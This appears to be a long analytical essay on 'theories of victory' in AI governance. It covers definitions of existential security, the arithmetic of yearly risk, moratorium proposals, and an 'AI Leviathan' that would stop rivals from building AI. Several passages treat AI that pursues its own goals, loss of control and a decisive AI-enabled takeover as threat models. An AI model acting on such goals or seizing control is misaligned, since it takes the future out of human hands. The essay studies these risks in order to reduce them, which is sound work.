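Rethink Priorities announced the survey on the forum on 17 March 2023, but the post didn't include any results. Readers had to request access to a Google Drive folder to see a summary. Two days later, a reader asked why the findings weren't in the post. Another replied that the report had a section explaining the reasons, which readers also had to request access to see.

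On 24 July, Aird wrote under the Rethink Priorities post that he had opened the folder to anyone with the link, though the sharing policy stayed in force. He had changed his view of the risks and benefits, and the folder had apparently reached the limit on how many people could be given individual access. Until then, he had approved every access request, generally within 24 hours.

So the restriction probably kept out few people who were determined to read the results, and judging by the number of requests, many were. But for four months, anyone who came across the post by chance saw only the questions. Even after July, a critic who wanted to use the results in public had to consider what the policy allowed. That made the survey more useful to funders and researchers inside the field than to outsiders who wanted to hold them to account, like the forum member who had asked about private documents.

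Aird gave general reasons for caution in the Hear This Idea interview, although he did not connect them with the survey. In AI governance, he worried less about secret technical facts than about drawing attention to ideas that were already public. For example, someone might try to frighten a successful entrepreneur by explaining how powerful advanced AI could be, only for the entrepreneur to decide to build it first. He considered research safer than direct action partly because researchers can review their findings before deciding whom to show.

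These are serious reasons to keep some plans private, especially those that depend on surprising or outmanoeuvring somebody. But secrecy also makes it difficult to tell a dangerous plan from a bad one. If only sympathetic readers see a theory of victory, they may miss a weak step that a diplomat or a company lawyer would have spotted at once.

### What funders asked of applicants

Open Philanthropy funded a survey about theories of victory, but public calls for proposals that require one are hard to find. Funders usually ask for a theory of change. Open Philanthropy included this among the criteria for its open call for work on AI governance, and kept it after changing its name to Coefficient Giving. The funder listed it first in its *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 25 January 2026. Assessors considered whether a project had a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe from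 transformative AI less likely or less severe, and whether that strategy justified the proposed activities.

Another funder, Longview Philanthropy, made a similar request in 2026. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invited work on the danger that AI could give a small group lasting control over everyone else, and asked for a defensible story of how each project would help people understand or reduce that danger. Longview acknowledged that crisp, confident theories of this kind are hard to form, and expected many of the people it funded to change course as they learned. It also looks for a "legible theory of change" when it makes grants from its Emerging Challenges Fund.

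These funders asked for less than a theory of victory. An applicant could explain how a project would lower the risk a little without explaining how humanity would eventually become safe. That was reasonable, because Coefficient Giving suggested spending no more than an hour on its first form, and a group that wants to train government officials can't be expected to solve the whole problem before it applies.

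Judging projects one at a time can miss conflicts between them. One applicant might propose tighter controls on chip exports to China, and another might propose talks to build trust between Chinese and American officials. Each project could have a sound theory of change, but the funder has to decide whether both belong in the same portfolio, and that depends on its larger plan.

The funders supported work on this larger question. Coefficient Giving invited research to improve the field's strategic clarity, and Longview Philanthropy included "positive visions to aim for" among the research it might fund. When Coefficient Giving closed its call, it said it would devote more staff time to finding and filling gaps that might be critical to getting through the arrival of transformative AI. Its staff need at least a rough idea of what a successful transition requires to identify such gaps.

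*We need unhobbled donors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applied the term to donors. It argues that individual donors are valuable because each has "a distinct theory of victory and risk appetite". A large funder may put most of its money behind one view of the world, so smaller donors can support approaches that would matter if that view were wrong. This is a good argument for variety as long as the donors' projects don't seriously undermine one another, the condition Maas called strategic coherence.

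## Three meanings of victory: avoiding catastrophe, existential security and the end of the acute risk period

Donors with different theories of victory may disagree about what counts as victory as well as how to achieve it. People in AI governance have used "victory" to mean avoiding a catastrophe, reaching a state in which existential risk stays very low, or ending the limited period in which a new technology makes catastrophe unusually likely (the acute risk period). A plan can achieve one of these without the others, largely because they differ in how long safety has to last.

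### Avoiding catastrophe

The loosest meaning appeared in a discussion about careers. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, a forum post, discussed whether people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks, should work on EU policy. One reader doubted it, arguing that governing AGI would need quick and decisive action, which the reader could imagine from the US government but hardly from the EU. The reader also expected states to fall back on competing for power if the world became frightening enough, and thought the EU would matter less then. The reader described this as working backwards from a "theory of victory", whereas the post had worked forwards towards gaining influence.

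Someone else objected that the reader had really worked backwards from a theory of catastrophe, arguing that even if states are likely to compete, people who want things to go well might try to make them cooperate. The poster replied that "victory" here meant avoiding catastrophic AGI, which could require more cooperative relations between countries.

That reply reconciled the two readers, but it left open which catastrophes count and how long humanity has to avoid them. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis addressed both questions in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (February 2024), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. He defined theories of victory as descriptions of how humanity could avert an existential catastrophe.

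Katzke wanted such theories because he did not trust forecasts about AI. Experts disagreed widely, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. In one long forecasting tournament, AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records argued for months without converging on the risk. He recommended that planners test each strategy against several plausible futures instead of relying on one prediction. For example, three possible dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty for alignment give nine futures, few enough to examine one by one. The number grows quickly as parameters are added, and one research team's 14 strategic parameters produced more than 15 million combinations.

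A planner needs to define success before judging whether a strategy works in any of these futures. Katzke thought a theory of victory might help more than a list of threats, because it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many. But he defined victory as avoiding a set of outcomes, so his definition offers this advantage only if the planner also describes what the world will look like once humanity has avoided them.

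He sorted the threats into deliberate misuse, destructive competition, accidents, and AI systems pursuing goals of their own. He pointed out that easy alignment would be a victory only over the last of these. A government could still use a perfectly obedient system to make its rule permanent.

Victory in this sense can include a disaster, as long as humanity recovers. In one good scenario that Katzke took from Hobbhahn and colleagues, an AI accident does great harm, the public demands action, and governments impose strict rules like those for nuclear power.

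### Existential security

The philosopher Toby Ord set a stricter goal in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He called it existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The philosopher William MacAskill had used the term in passing on a podcast in 2018, but Ord gave it a detailed meaning. Michael Aird, who later helped run the Rethink Priorities survey, collected the main passages in *What is existential security* (2020).

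Ord's goal requires humanity to preserve its potential by getting out of immediate danger and to protect that potential by setting up lasting safeguards. He compared the first task to fighting the latest fire and the second to making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. People could work on both at once. They would not have to foresee every future danger, as long as they built institutions that would take new ones seriously from the start.

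Existential security was also only the first phase of Ord's plan. The second was a "long reflection", in which humanity works out what kind of future it wants, and the third was the attempt to achieve it. Ord wanted humanity to set a risk budget for its entire future, so that the total risk stayed small however many centuries passed. He thought that reducing risk to zero was impossible and that trying to might be counterproductive.

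### How yearly risks add up

A risk that looks tolerable in any one year can become close to certain over a long period. If the chance of catastrophe each year is *r*, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three constant annual risks and also includes a risk that falls steadily.

| Risk per year | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over all time |
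|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 63% | Over 99.9% | Approaches 100% |
| 0.1%, constant | 10% | 63% | Approaches 100% |
| One in a million, constant | 0.01% | 0.1% | Approaches 100% |
| 1% at first, halving every 20 years | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The constant 0.1 per cent risk is safer than the falling risk over the first century, but far more dangerous over a thousand years. In the last row, the yearly risks shrink so fast that their sum never exceeds about 29 percentage points, which gives a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. Nearly all of that risk comes in the first hundred years, and if humanity survives them, it faces less than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe after that.

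Katzke used the 1 per cent example to explain a condition he called sustainability. He thought a theory of victory should be plausible and guide action, and should ideally keep reducing the risk rather than just hold it at a low constant level. If the risk stays constant, the expected time until catastrophe never gets longer, and catastrophe eventually becomes likely. A falling risk lengthens that time each year, and the cumulative risk may level off.

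A commenter agreed that 1 per cent a year was unacceptable but questioned whether the risk had to keep falling. If the constant rate were so low that the expected time until failure was many millions of years, the commenter would rather spend money on other projects. They also thought almost all the difficulty lay in reaching an acceptable rate. Katzke accepted that expected survival of millions of years would also be sustainable, but he wasn't sure about the second claim. He suggested that the risk of nuclear war might have been acceptable after the Soviet Union fell if it had continued to decline, but it did not.

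The commenter was right about the arithmetic, and Ord's own example is similar. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last 100 more centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 and so on, humanity would have a more than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. But Aird noticed that a tiny constant risk would also be enough if the future has an end. If the last stars die in a trillion years, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 per cent.

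Katzke's worry is stronger as a point about institutions. A low rate has to survive changes of government, new technologies and people forgetting why they adopted the safeguards. People also couldn't confirm the rate by waiting. A world with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe, so its inhabitants could easily think the yearly risk was one in a million. A planner who relies on a tiny constant risk therefore needs a good explanation of what keeps it tiny. A planner who expects the risk to fall needs an equally good explanation of why it will, but doesn't have to achieve near-perfect safety immediately.

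Katzke also allowed that a plan to make humanity sustainably safe might be too hard to carry out at first, in which case it could be better to start with an easier plan that buys time.

### The end of the acute risk period

The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked out a version of that compromise years earlier. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future to the present. It thought people could say very little with confidence about what such a future should be like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one vision of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity would therefore need a stable period to improve its judgement and finish solving alignment.

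Before that could begin, someone would have to end the acute risk period. MIRI expected people to make irreversible decisions very badly while AGI threatened to destroy them within decades. The period would end once nobody could destroy the world with AGI. Humanity might still face other dangers and not know what future to aim for, but it would have time to think.

MIRI thought the most likely way to reach this point was to use AGI itself. A careful project would build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities needed to end the danger, and use it for a small set of science and engineering tasks. These tasks would produce a technology that could end the acute risk period. The project would need tight security, trustworthy leadership and a big enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. It would also need to understand how its system solved problems, so it would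 have to choose an understandable design early on. MIRI intended its own research to help with that choice, which was the step in this plan furthest from victory.

Some readers took this chain for MIRI's organisational plan. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, corrected them in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. He explained that MIRI was not trying to build AGI, and that the chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen in the world if things turned out well. It was a theory of victory for the world as a whole, written before the term was common in AI governance. Like the later forum definitions, it assumed success, so it did not estimate how likely success was.

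MIRI kept this goal when it changed its strategy. By 2020 its leaders had concluded that the research they began in 2017 had largely failed. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, but saw some hope in how seriously the public and politicians had taken the danger after the release of ChatGPT. It decided to prioritise winning support for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It still hoped humanity might take on a huge project "aimed at ending the acute risk period".

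MIRI's later writing concentrates on the halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of its governance team used "acute risk mitigation" much more narrowly, to mean the ability to respond quickly to urgent threats such as a rogue AI system. They thought this would be insufficient without a long moratorium. MIRI's post *Announcing* (June 2026) described the organization's work since 2024 as telling policymakers and the public about the risks and the need for a global halt.

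MIRI never meant a halt to be permanent, however. Its 2024 update said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Its governance team's draft agreement aims to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence, and the word "premature" also appears in the title of MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

### Which meaning spread furthest

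Existential security seems to be the most widely adopted explicit definition of victory in AI governance. Katzke and Bullock adopted it as the field's central goal in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*. Notes published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, repeat their definition and treat a theory of victory as roughly what a strategy should provide. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Existential security*, summarizes Ord's idea as "a stable state of negligible existential risk".

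MIRI's meaning of victory reached AI governance mainly through one type of plan. Of the five candidate plans linked to the Rethink Priorities survey, only the one that relies on a single company's aligned AI mentions the acute risk period. Räuker and Aird's description of that plan matches MIRI's wording from 2017, including the phrase "minimal aligned AGI".

The use of "victory" to mean avoiding catastrophe is harder to trace, because people who never define the term often seem to mean something like this. It may well be the most common meaning in conversation. This account is based on a handful of documents, which record the definitions people wrote down and passed on, but not how many people held each one.

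### Three test cases

Which plans look complete depends on the meaning of victory. The table shows whether three outcomes that a planner might aim for or settle for count as victory under each meaning.

| Outcome | Avoiding catastrophe | Existential security | End of the acute risk period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-year halt to AI development that then lapses | Victory until it lapses | Not a victory | Not a victory, only an interruption |
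| A stable standoff between AI powers with a small yearly risk | Victory for as long as it holds | Not a victory unless the risk is minute or keeps falling | Victory if it gives humanity time to plan |
| A secure world order that nobody can ever change | Victory, unless permanent oppression counts as a catastrophe | Not a victory under Ord's definition if it destroys most of humanity's potential | The period ends, but humanity can't use the time it has gained |

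Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year without a halt and 0.1 per cent a year during a halt that lasts 30 years. Over those 30 years, the halt cuts the chance of catastrophe from about 26 per cent to 3 per cent. Someone who only wants to avoid catastrophe in that time has won. But if the risk then returns to 1 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe over the full century is about 52 per cent, compared with 63 per cent without a halt. If researchers instead use the 30 years well, so that the annual risk starts at 1 per cent when the halt ends but then halves every 20 years, the total chance over all time is about 28 per cent, so most of the benefit comes from what people do during the halt.

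Proponents of such delays generally recognise this. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the delay was meant to give the world time to get ready. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set no end date. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, and restrict research that brought superintelligence closer. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues hoped it could serve as an end goal for AI governance.

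Barnett and Scher were more guarded, listing "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt and leaving most questions about what to do during a moratorium to the future. Deferring these questions is defensible if the people running the halt will know much more than anyone does today, but it makes the length of the halt critical. If algorithms keep improving, developers will need fewer chips to build a dangerous system, and inspectors will find it harder to catch them. In a forum discussion of the draft agreement, one critic reported that similar arrangements had often broken down in war games.

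The critic also feared that a ban on AI research would slow alignment research, because some of it requires studying capable systems. A planner who counts the halt itself as victory might accept this delay to make the rules easier to enforce, but for a planner who wants existential security, it could defeat the purpose of the halt.

In Barnett and Scher's "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, powerful countries keep one another's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. If such a standoff carried a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, the risk over 50 years would be about 5 per cent. That might be an acceptable risk while governments negotiate something better, so the standoff could count as the end of the acute risk period. At 1 per cent a year, the risk over 50 years would be nearly 40 per cent, and it would make little sense to say that the acute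 danger had passed.

Even the safer standoff fails Ord's test as a permanent arrangement, because it has a 63 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe within 1,000 years. It might pass Katzke and Bullock's looser test, which requires an expected time to failure of only several hundred or several thousand years. So two people who both say they want existential security can disagree about whether this standoff provides it.

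In practice, people would mainly dispute the yearly risk. Barnett and Scher rated the scenario's risk of war as high and its stability as ambiguous. The standoff works only if each country can see what its rivals are doing and can sabotage a project before it yields a decisive advantage. Better security around AI projects would help keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, but it could also prevent countries from monitoring each other. A planner who saw the standoff as the final goal would try to make it more stable, while one who saw it as a way to buy time would also work on replacing it with an agreement, even if the talks made it slightly less stable.

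A world government that nobody could change, with complete control over AI, might prevent war, terrorism and rogue AI systems for ever. If victory means avoiding catastrophic AGI, and "catastrophic" means that a great many people die, such a government would count as victory, however badly it treated its subjects. Katzke counted permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so his version of the same meaning would rule out a cruel government. It is less clear whether it would also rule out a tolerable but stagnant one.

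Ord's definition deals with this case better than its short summaries do. An order that permanently ruled out most good futures would destroy humanity's potential, and so would be an existential catastrophe, even if its subjects were comfortable. But the phrase "a stable state of negligible existential risk" can hide this problem, because once humanity has lost its potential, the remaining risk of losing it is negligible. A planner who considered only future risk might therefore count even the worst possible world as a complete success.

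Under MIRI's scheme, the unchangeable order would end the acute risk period but defeat the purpose of stability, which was to let people reach sound conclusions about the future and act on them. People might still reach those conclusions, but they could never act on them because nobody could change the order.

The measures that would prevent a catastrophe could also help to produce this outcome. Barnett and Scher warned that a long moratorium would need centralised control over computing power, which creates a major risk of authoritarian rule. They rated the risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low under their favoured halt, but the risk of a bad permanent outcome as moderate. Assessing only the risk of catastrophe would therefore miss the halt's highest-rated risk.

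### Security and the quality of the future

Existential security can also seem too modest a goal, because humanity could keep its potential and never do anything worthwhile with it. People could be safe and free to change course, yet remain poor, unjust or indifferent to suffering for thousands of years. A funder that judges plans only by how much security they provide may prefer a plan that makes survival slightly more likely to one that makes the surviving world much better.

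For example, suppose one plan gives a 90 per cent chance of survival and leads to a future worth 30 points out of 100, while another gives an 80 per cent chance and leads to a future worth 60. The safer plan has an expected value of 27 points (0.9 × 30), and the riskier one 48 (0.8 × 60). A funder that ignored the quality of the future would choose the safer plan.

The usual reply is that security keeps humanity's options open. Nobody can confidently produce those points now. Ord put reflection after security for this reason, and MIRI expected a rush to the "best" future to go badly wrong. The 30-point future may improve if people in it can still learn and change their minds, whereas extinction is final. On this view, trying to choose the ideal future today is riskier than making sure that later generations can choose.

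The reply works only if later generations can choose. Institutions built for an emergency may refuse to give up their powers, and whoever controls AI at the end of the acute risk period may not want a long discussion with everyone else. Waiting also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities. And some choices can't wait, such as who governs the institutions that keep the world safe. A commitment to keeping options open doesn't settle those choices, but it is a reason to avoid irreversible ones.

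People also disagree about what counts as a good use of the future. A commenter on Katzke and Bullock's paper pointed out that some thinkers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, regard AI systems as humanity's "mind children" and accept that people may eventually give way to them. To someone with that view, human extinction could be a victory. The commenter disagreed, arguing that if worldwide totalitarianism can't count as victory, neither can extinction. But that argument relies on values that most people share, and a definition of victory based only on the level of risk doesn't include them.

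In work from 2025 and 2026, the goal has begun to include more than survival, mostly through added conditions. Barnett and Scher wanted humanity "to first minimize existential risk and then realize a prosperous future". They asked what might make people wiser as well as safer, how countries could share the benefits of AI during a moratorium, and which controls would make an international AI project properly democratic. Longview Philanthropy also requested "positive visions" in 2026.

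These questions would change what a planner does. A treaty that shared the benefits of AI and let its members replace the people enforcing it would be harder to negotiate than a ban alone, but less likely to become an order that nobody could change. Even so, most of the roughly 400 research questions Barnett and Scher listed are about preventing disaster, and only a few lines are about the prosperous future.

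## Katzke and Bullock's 2024 case for theories of victory

In June 2024, Convergence Analysis published *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, in which Katzke and Bullock argued that the field should aim for existential security and explain how it expects to achieve it. Earlier writers had mostly used the term to ask one another for plans. Katzke and Bullock set out criteria a plan should meet, then discussed three candidates without choosing among them: a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, a powerful AI system that stops anyone from building a rival, and an effort to make defensive technology advance faster than offensive technology.

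### The tests

Katzke and Bullock divide a theory of victory into an endgame and a strategy. The endgame is the lasting state that people hope to reach, and the strategy is a story about how they reach it.

Katzke and Bullock argued that an endgame has to be existentially secure. To the objection that risk can only be managed continually, never eliminated, they replied that even a small constant risk eventually ends in catastrophe. But their test for security, an expected time to failure of at least several hundred years, is more lenient than that reply implies. If the risk is constant and the expected time is 300 years, the chance of failure in the first century is about 28 per cent.

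Katzke and Bullock also require an endgame to preserve optionality, so that later generations can still choose a different future. An endgame doesn't have to describe a flourishing civilisation, but it has to leave one possible. This requirement is meant to rule out a permanent dystopia and even a permanently mediocre world. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, had pointed out that the first future on offer isn't necessarily the best one, even if AI poses no existential risk. Katzke and Bullock thought the same of the first safe endgame people come up with.

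Katzke and Bullock argue that a strategy has to be plausible and has to tell people what to do. In their view, persuading every major AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily would fail the first test. An unforeseen technical barrier might halt AI progress for good, but relying on one would fail the second, because "getting lucky" is not a plan. They set no minimum probability for a plausible strategy, so the first test can exclude far-fetched strategies but can't rank the rest.

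Finally, the whole theory has to be robust, meaning it passes the other tests in every plausible scenario, whether transformative AI arrives soon or late and whether it is easy or hard to make safe.

These tests cover only the risk from AI. Katzke and Bullock acknowledged that the best plan for AI might not be the best plan for existential risk in general, because advanced AI could help protect people from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. If two theories had equal effects on AI risk, they might prefer the one that gave humanity the benefits of advanced AI sooner. This preference only breaks ties, so a planner who looked at AI first would choose a plan with a 2 per cent risk from AI and a 6 per cent risk from everything else over one with a 3 per cent risk from each, even though the first plan's total risk is higher (about 8 per cent, against 6).

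### The nuclear comparison

Katzke and Bullock considered nuclear weapons the richest precedent for a new technology that threatens human survival. In the 1940s, scientists and philosophers proposed two ways of dealing with the bomb that closely resemble two of the paper's plans for AI.

One was an agreement between states. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate before they began an arms race. He interested President Franklin Roosevelt in the idea, but a meeting with Winston Churchill went badly, and Roosevelt deferred to Churchill. Albert Einstein later argued for a federal world government. He thought the alternatives, a preventive war or a world of nuclear-armed states, would both end in a war that destroyed civilisation. If the Soviet bloc refused to join the federation, he hoped that time and events would lead it to join later. Even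 Edward Teller, the "father of the hydrogen bomb", once called for world government.

The Second World War made it very hard to prevent the first atomic bomb. Otto Frisch, a physicist who worked on it, recalled that "we were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious". But Katzke and Bullock thought states might still have agreed to stop before the danger became existential, which in their view happened only when both sides had hydrogen bombs and much larger arsenals. No other country tested a nuclear weapon until 1949. An agreement would have been easier to reach and enforce because a nuclear weapon has only one use, only well-resourced states can build one, and satellites and inspectors can detect much of the work.

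The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a similar end state but proposed a different route. In an essay written soon after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he called for an international authority that would control all uranium and have the sole power to make atomic bombs. The United States could create it by using its temporary monopoly on the bomb to make every other country either join a close American alliance or disarm. Russell expected any wars this required to be short.

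Einstein rejected preventive war because no military leader had suggested that America could force a Russian surrender without a ground invasion of Europe and Asia. He thought that even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and the victors policing the Soviet Union for generations. Katzke and Bullock found these reasons compelling. But they also wrote that its nuclear monopoly gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else), or at least the threat of one. If Einstein was right, the monopoly did not come close to giving the United States that power, and Russell's plan is a poor model for using AI to get it.

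Neither plan succeeded, and the nuclear powers came to rely on mutually assured destruction, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Katzke and Bullock did not count this as existential security. Deterrence works only as long as the governments act rationally enough. They noted that nobody has used a nuclear weapon destructively since 1945, but that record can't show that deterrence will hold for centuries.

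They thought the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI broke down in several places:

- **Control.** A bomb does not pursue goals of its own. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb, feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but this proved unfounded. The developers of a superintelligent system could lose control of it, so building one might be against the interests even of a state that wants military dominance.
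- **Other uses.** Transformative AI could improve medicine and make countries richer, so it is harder to argue against building it.
- **Copying.** The first such systems will probably come from rich companies or states, but thieves could copy them, or their developers might release them. They could therefore spread much faster than nuclear weapons.
- **Defence.** A nuclear weapon can deter an attack but can't stop another one that is already on its way. AI could strengthen defences as well as attacks.

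The first difference strengthens the case for a moratorium, but the next two make one harder to agree on and enforce. The last allows a plan with no nuclear equivalent.

A commenter on the paper doubted that the approach could work, since military theories of victory come from studying what has failed in war and AI planners have no such record. The nuclear case is a partial answer because it provides a record of plans that failed or that nobody tried. But it is only one case, and it includes no example of humanity reaching existential security.

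### A moratorium

In the moratorium endgame, nobody develops AI beyond an agreed threshold, or particular dangerous kinds of AI, while the agreement lasts. States would achieve this by negotiating the limits and setting up institutions with effective control over computing power.

Katzke and Bullock drew on two versions of the proposal. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, argued that people could get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI without building superhuman general-purpose systems. If some benefits did require such systems, humanity could build them later, once it had good reason to think they were safe, but it probably couldn't undo the decision to build them. For enforcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed in an essay for *Time* that governments shut down the largest computing clusters,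 track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power used in training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He allowed no exceptions for armed forces, and thought states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Katzke and Bullock's main doubt concerns incentives. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from advanced AI has a strong reason to build it first, and a state without that fear would still give up medical and economic benefits by not building it. Overcoming both incentives would take more global coordination than governments have ever achieved. Katzke and Bullock found the historical record mixed. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have largely succeeded since the end of the Cold War, except in North Korea, but disarmament has gone less well. Computing power may be more like fossil fuels, which are also useful but dangerous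 without restrictions, and which governments have struggled to limit. The progress on nuclear weapons came after people had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and climate change was slow enough for experts to reach a consensus and develop renewable energy. With AI, there may be no survivable warning and less time to respond.

Another commenter thought a lasting moratorium would be even harder than the paper suggested, because better algorithms might eventually allow a laptop to run a dangerous system. Inspectors would then have to control personal computers as well as data centres. The commenter thought controlling data centres alone might be enough for 10 or 20 years, which would suit a temporary halt to give researchers time to work on alignment. Nobody knows how far algorithms can improve, and the feasibility of an indefinite moratorium depends partly on this.

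### Moratorium proposals at the end of 2026

In September 2026, two years after the paper, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar listed penalties of up to 20 years in prison, which they compared to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

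The bill's threshold is lower than its name suggests. According to that summary, the ban covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) pointed out that the first trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors had said today's models can automate such research. By the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already have. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" covering only AI that repeatedly designs better AI, which he thought might win some Republican support.

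A national ban can't provide existential security on its own, because developers elsewhere could continue. The bill would therefore require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. President Donald Trump opposed international control altogether. In a speech at the United Nations that September, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Katzke and Bullock expected this belief to make a moratorium very difficult.

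Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders planned to reintroduce the bill in January 2027. A Democratic majority can give it hearings and perhaps a vote, but Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Public opinion may help the sponsors. In December, Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that about two in three Americans said in a Politico poll that there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity.

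Campaigners were also pressing governments directly. After world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discussed new commitments by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations as part of a proposed slowdown. Katzke and Bullock had dismissed the idea that every major company would voluntarily stop. A slowdown requires less of companies, so it is more plausible, but it wouldn't produce the same end state as stopping.

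### An AI Leviathan

The second candidate is named after the all-powerful sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), who keeps the peace because nobody is strong enough to resist. In this endgame, a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, stops anyone else from developing transformative AI. The first developer might create it alone and impose a moratorium by force or by what Katzke and Bullock called "superintelligent diplomacy", much as Russell wanted America to do with the bomb. Or several states might create it together because they feared a world with many competing AI powers.

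The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described the cooperative version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an agency able to enforce treaties on matters vital to rival states would have to be a "singleton", a power with no equal. Its creators might already be superintelligent, which would improve their chances of making it serve all parties. The economist Samuel Hammond worried more about what such a power would do. He feared that AI would push liberal democracies towards either a global surveillance state or collapse, and proposed a "bounded leviathan" that people could still control.

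The Leviathan is meant to solve the moratorium's enforcement problem, but it can do so only if its developers can control it. Katzke and Bullock wrote that the Leviathan isn't worth building if the first transformative AI is more likely to pursue harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan.

This rule compares the wrong quantities. Assuming that failure is equally bad in both cases, a planner should compare the Leviathan's chance of success with the moratorium's. If the chance of harmful goals is 30 per cent and the moratorium has a 20 per cent chance of success, the rule rejects the Leviathan, even though the Leviathan could have up to a 70 per cent chance of success. If the figures are 40 and 70 per cent, the rule doesn't reject the Leviathan, even though its chance of success is at most 60 per cent. These percentages for the Leviathan are upper limits because it could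 have harmless goals and still fail in other ways.

One way is lock-in, in which humanity might be unable to correct mistakes in the Leviathan's design. Hammond's bounded version would keep people in charge, but malicious or foolish people could then misuse that control, and a Leviathan with tighter limits might be worse at enforcing the moratorium. Katzke and Bullock also found the plan underspecified. It leaves open who would build the Leviathan, when they would give it power, and how they would make it represent humanity's collective interests, if anyone can identify them.

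The single-developer route also depends on a decisive strategic advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the main reason to expect one. A small lead could grow very quickly once one side automates AI research and its systems start to improve one another. The political scientist James Fearon disagreed in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a state with a Leviathan couldn't safely force another nuclear power to stop its AI programme.

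The commenter who rejected the military approach also raised the problem of espionage. Spies at Los Alamos helped the Soviet Union end the American nuclear monopoly, and the commenter thought that others would steal AI in the same way. The paper's defenders replied that transformative AI might provide cybersecurity that nobody without it could break. But this would protect a monopoly only after somebody had one, and a thief who copied the system during training or soon afterwards would have transformative AI too.

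Katzke later argued against the race that the unilateral route might require. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assumed that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. These assumptions might persuade the United States to race towards superintelligence, but Katzke and Futerman concluded that, under them, a race would make three disasters more likely: war between great powers, loss of control over AI, and the erosion of liberal democracy. War becomes more likely because a rival that expects to lose everything has good reason to attack first. The argument does not rule out a Leviathan that states build together, but those states would need much of the trust that a moratorium requires.

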